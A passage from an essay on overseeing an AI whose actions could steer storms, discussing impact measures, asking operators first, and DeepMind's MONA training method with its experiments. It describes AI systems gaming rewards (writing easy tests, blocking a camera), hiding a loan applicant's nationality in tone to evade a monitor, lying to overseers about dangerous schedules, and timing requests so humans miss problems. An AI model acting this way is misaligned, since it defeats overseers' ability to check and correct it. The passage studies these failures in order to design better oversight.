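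For the same reason, the fourth design doesn't protect the city in the second case. The AI isn't aiming at the city, so only the blurred forecast applies, and the AI sends the storm there even if waiting a day would have no downside. The design also blocks the rescue in the third case, because turning a storm away also counts as steering. That is a loss, but an AI that may redirect storms whenever it thinks the result is better would be deciding for everyone where storms should go.

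### Asking people first

The remaining option is for the AI to report what it foresees and let people decide. Arbital suggests that even if an impact measure can't serve as a penalty, it could sort a plan's effects by size, so that operators would hear about every large one. Lindner and colleagues similarly suggest treating a high penalty as a signal to ask the designer for feedback, which they think could help when the task and the penalty conflict.

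In the second case, the AI would tell its operators that starting the pumps on Tuesday would send a storm to the city and that starting them on Wednesday wouldn't, so they would choose Wednesday. In the third case, officials could weigh the danger to the city against the danger to anyone in the storm's new path, much as the analysts of hurricane seeding did in 1972. Unlike a penalty, this design can use the AI's foresight to protect people.

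It works only if the AI doesn't learn to get around the people who decide. MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), a training method from Google DeepMind (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2025), addresses part of that problem.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, training favours acts that lead to the highest total reward over time:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the current step, r₁ is the reward for the next one, and γ is a discount on later rewards. An AI can therefore learn an early step that looks harmless but sets up a large reward later, even if nobody understands the plan. MONA replaces everything after the first term with an overseer's judgement, A₀, of how useful the step will be:

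r₀ + A₀

The overseer makes this judgement without seeing what the step leads to, so a clever plan earns the AI nothing extra unless the overseer can see why each step helps. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an AI trained this way has no incentive to control later states or rewards, though it still has one to influence the approval it gets now.

### Three experiments with MONA

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings. Both methods used the same feedback.

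In the first experiment, a language model wrote ten tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned one reward for writing correct tests, even if too easy, and another for passing them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write easy tests and then poor programs that passed them. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests but wrote better programs, as measured by a separate set of good tests.

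In the second, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then used the rewritten version to accept or reject the loan. The data were artificial, and nationality always predicted the right answer. A monitor penalized any mention of it. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in its tone. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and those of an otherwise identical English teacher with more doubt. Its decisions were more accurate than they could have been without the nationality, and the monitor rarely detected this. With MONA, changing the applicant's nationality made no difference to the model's decisions.

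The third was a simple game in which an agent pushes a box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in. With ordinary training, the agent used one box to block the camera and then pushed both boxes in. With MONA, it pushed in one box, as intended.

In the original results for a neural-network agent in this game, ordinary training led to cheating 91.5% of the time, while MONA led to no cheating and to the intended behaviour 99.9% of the time. Those runs used perfect approval. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced it with the judgement of a small trained model, and the best agent never cheated but showed the intended behaviour only 11.9% of the time. Heath's runs were short pilots, with at most about 3,000 training steps compared with roughly a million in the original, so the agent may have avoided cheating only because it had learned so little.

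None of these settings is chaotic, but MONA should remove the reward for steering storms. The benefit of a wrecked city would come long after the AI had chosen its pump schedule, so it would not count toward the AI's reward. Overseers who couldn't tell where each schedule would send a storm would have no reason to favor the harmful one. They wouldn't need to detect the steering, which is a great advantage when the AI is the better forecaster.

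MONA alone wouldn't make the AI warn anyone about the storm in the second case. The overseers would have to approve of useful warnings as well as good pump schedules.

### Whose forecast should the overseers use?

Overseers also need a forecast to decide what to approve. Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to construct the approval, from the safest to one that amounts to ordinary training. In the safest, overseers approve a step only if it would help them finish the task themselves. That is very restrictive, so Farquhar and colleagues expect it will often be better to judge how useful the step will be if the AI continues the task.

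Overseers could also rely on a more powerful predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market. This would let the AI use plans that the overseers couldn't evaluate alone, but the overseers would have to trust the predictor. In the loan experiment, traders in a prediction market might spot the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high score without mentioning the cheating. A superb weather forecaster could mislead overseers in the same way if they asked only how well each pump schedule would work. It might rate Tuesday's schedule highest because a ruined city would make electricity cheaper. The overseers would also have to ask what each schedule would do to other people.

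They must also not base approval on results. In another version of the loan experiment, a fixed copy of the model made the final decision and approval depended on whether that decision was right, and the hidden nationalities came back. Rewarding an AI after a hurricane season with little damage could likewise teach it to steer hurricanes.

MONA has a drawback, which Farquhar and colleagues illustrate with the Go program AlphaGo. AlphaGo's 37th move in one game of a 2016 match looked like a mistake to top players but turned out to be brilliant. AlphaGo probably couldn't have learned that move under MONA, because no human overseer would have approved it in advance.

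Running the pumps for an extra hour to save a city would look just as pointless. The AI could explain the plan first. MONA allows this but warns that explanations also make it easier to win approval for a bad step. Overseers would need some way to check whether the explanation was true.

### Checking the forecasts

Operators could test whether the AI can predict the effects of its own acts. Before each week's cooling, the AI would write a separate weather forecast for each of ten ordinary cooling schedules. The operators would replace any schedule that it expected to do serious harm, then pick one of the ten at random to run. Afterwards, they would check which of the ten forecasts came closest to the actual weather.

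If the AI can't tell the schedules' effects apart, the forecast for the schedule they drew will come closest about one time in ten. Seven or more matches in 20 weeks would be good evidence that the AI could foresee what each schedule would do, since that would happen by chance only about once in 400 such trials. Ordinary forecast scores can't show this, because a model can predict the weather well and still badly misjudge how fast small differences grow.

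The random draw would also make it harder for the AI to steer, since it would no longer choose the schedule. But it could still lie about which schedules were dangerous until only the ones it liked were left in the draw. Forecasting harmless weeks accurately wouldn't prove that its warnings were honest.

### Too many effects to report

An AI that can foresee how its actions change the weather could overwhelm its operators with reports. Suppose it decides every hour how hard to run the pumps, and foresees that each decision will change the weather in 1,000 places. That makes nearly nine million effects a year. But if it reported only the decisions that change whether a severe storm hits a town, and those were one in 200, operators would get about 44 warnings a year, which they could handle.

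The cut-off creates a loophole, because an AI could steer many moderate storms that each fall just below it. Besides individual warnings, operators would need running totals, such as how much storm damage the AI's choices had added or prevented in each region.

People may also stop reading the warnings carefully. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes how this can get worse over time. If developers treat every approval as a success, training can favour confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim. An AI that can predict what its overseers won't inspect could also time its requests or word its explanations so that the overseers miss a problem. MONA doesn't prevent this, because it rewards winning approval for a single step.

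Operators may not want the warnings. Negligence law judges people by what they know, so each warning could make a company liable where a competitor with a less capable AI would not be. This gives the company a reason to switch the warnings off. Courts could remove that reason by treating a company that did so as if it had read them, much as Judge Hand held the tug owners responsible for a forecast they missed because they had no radio.
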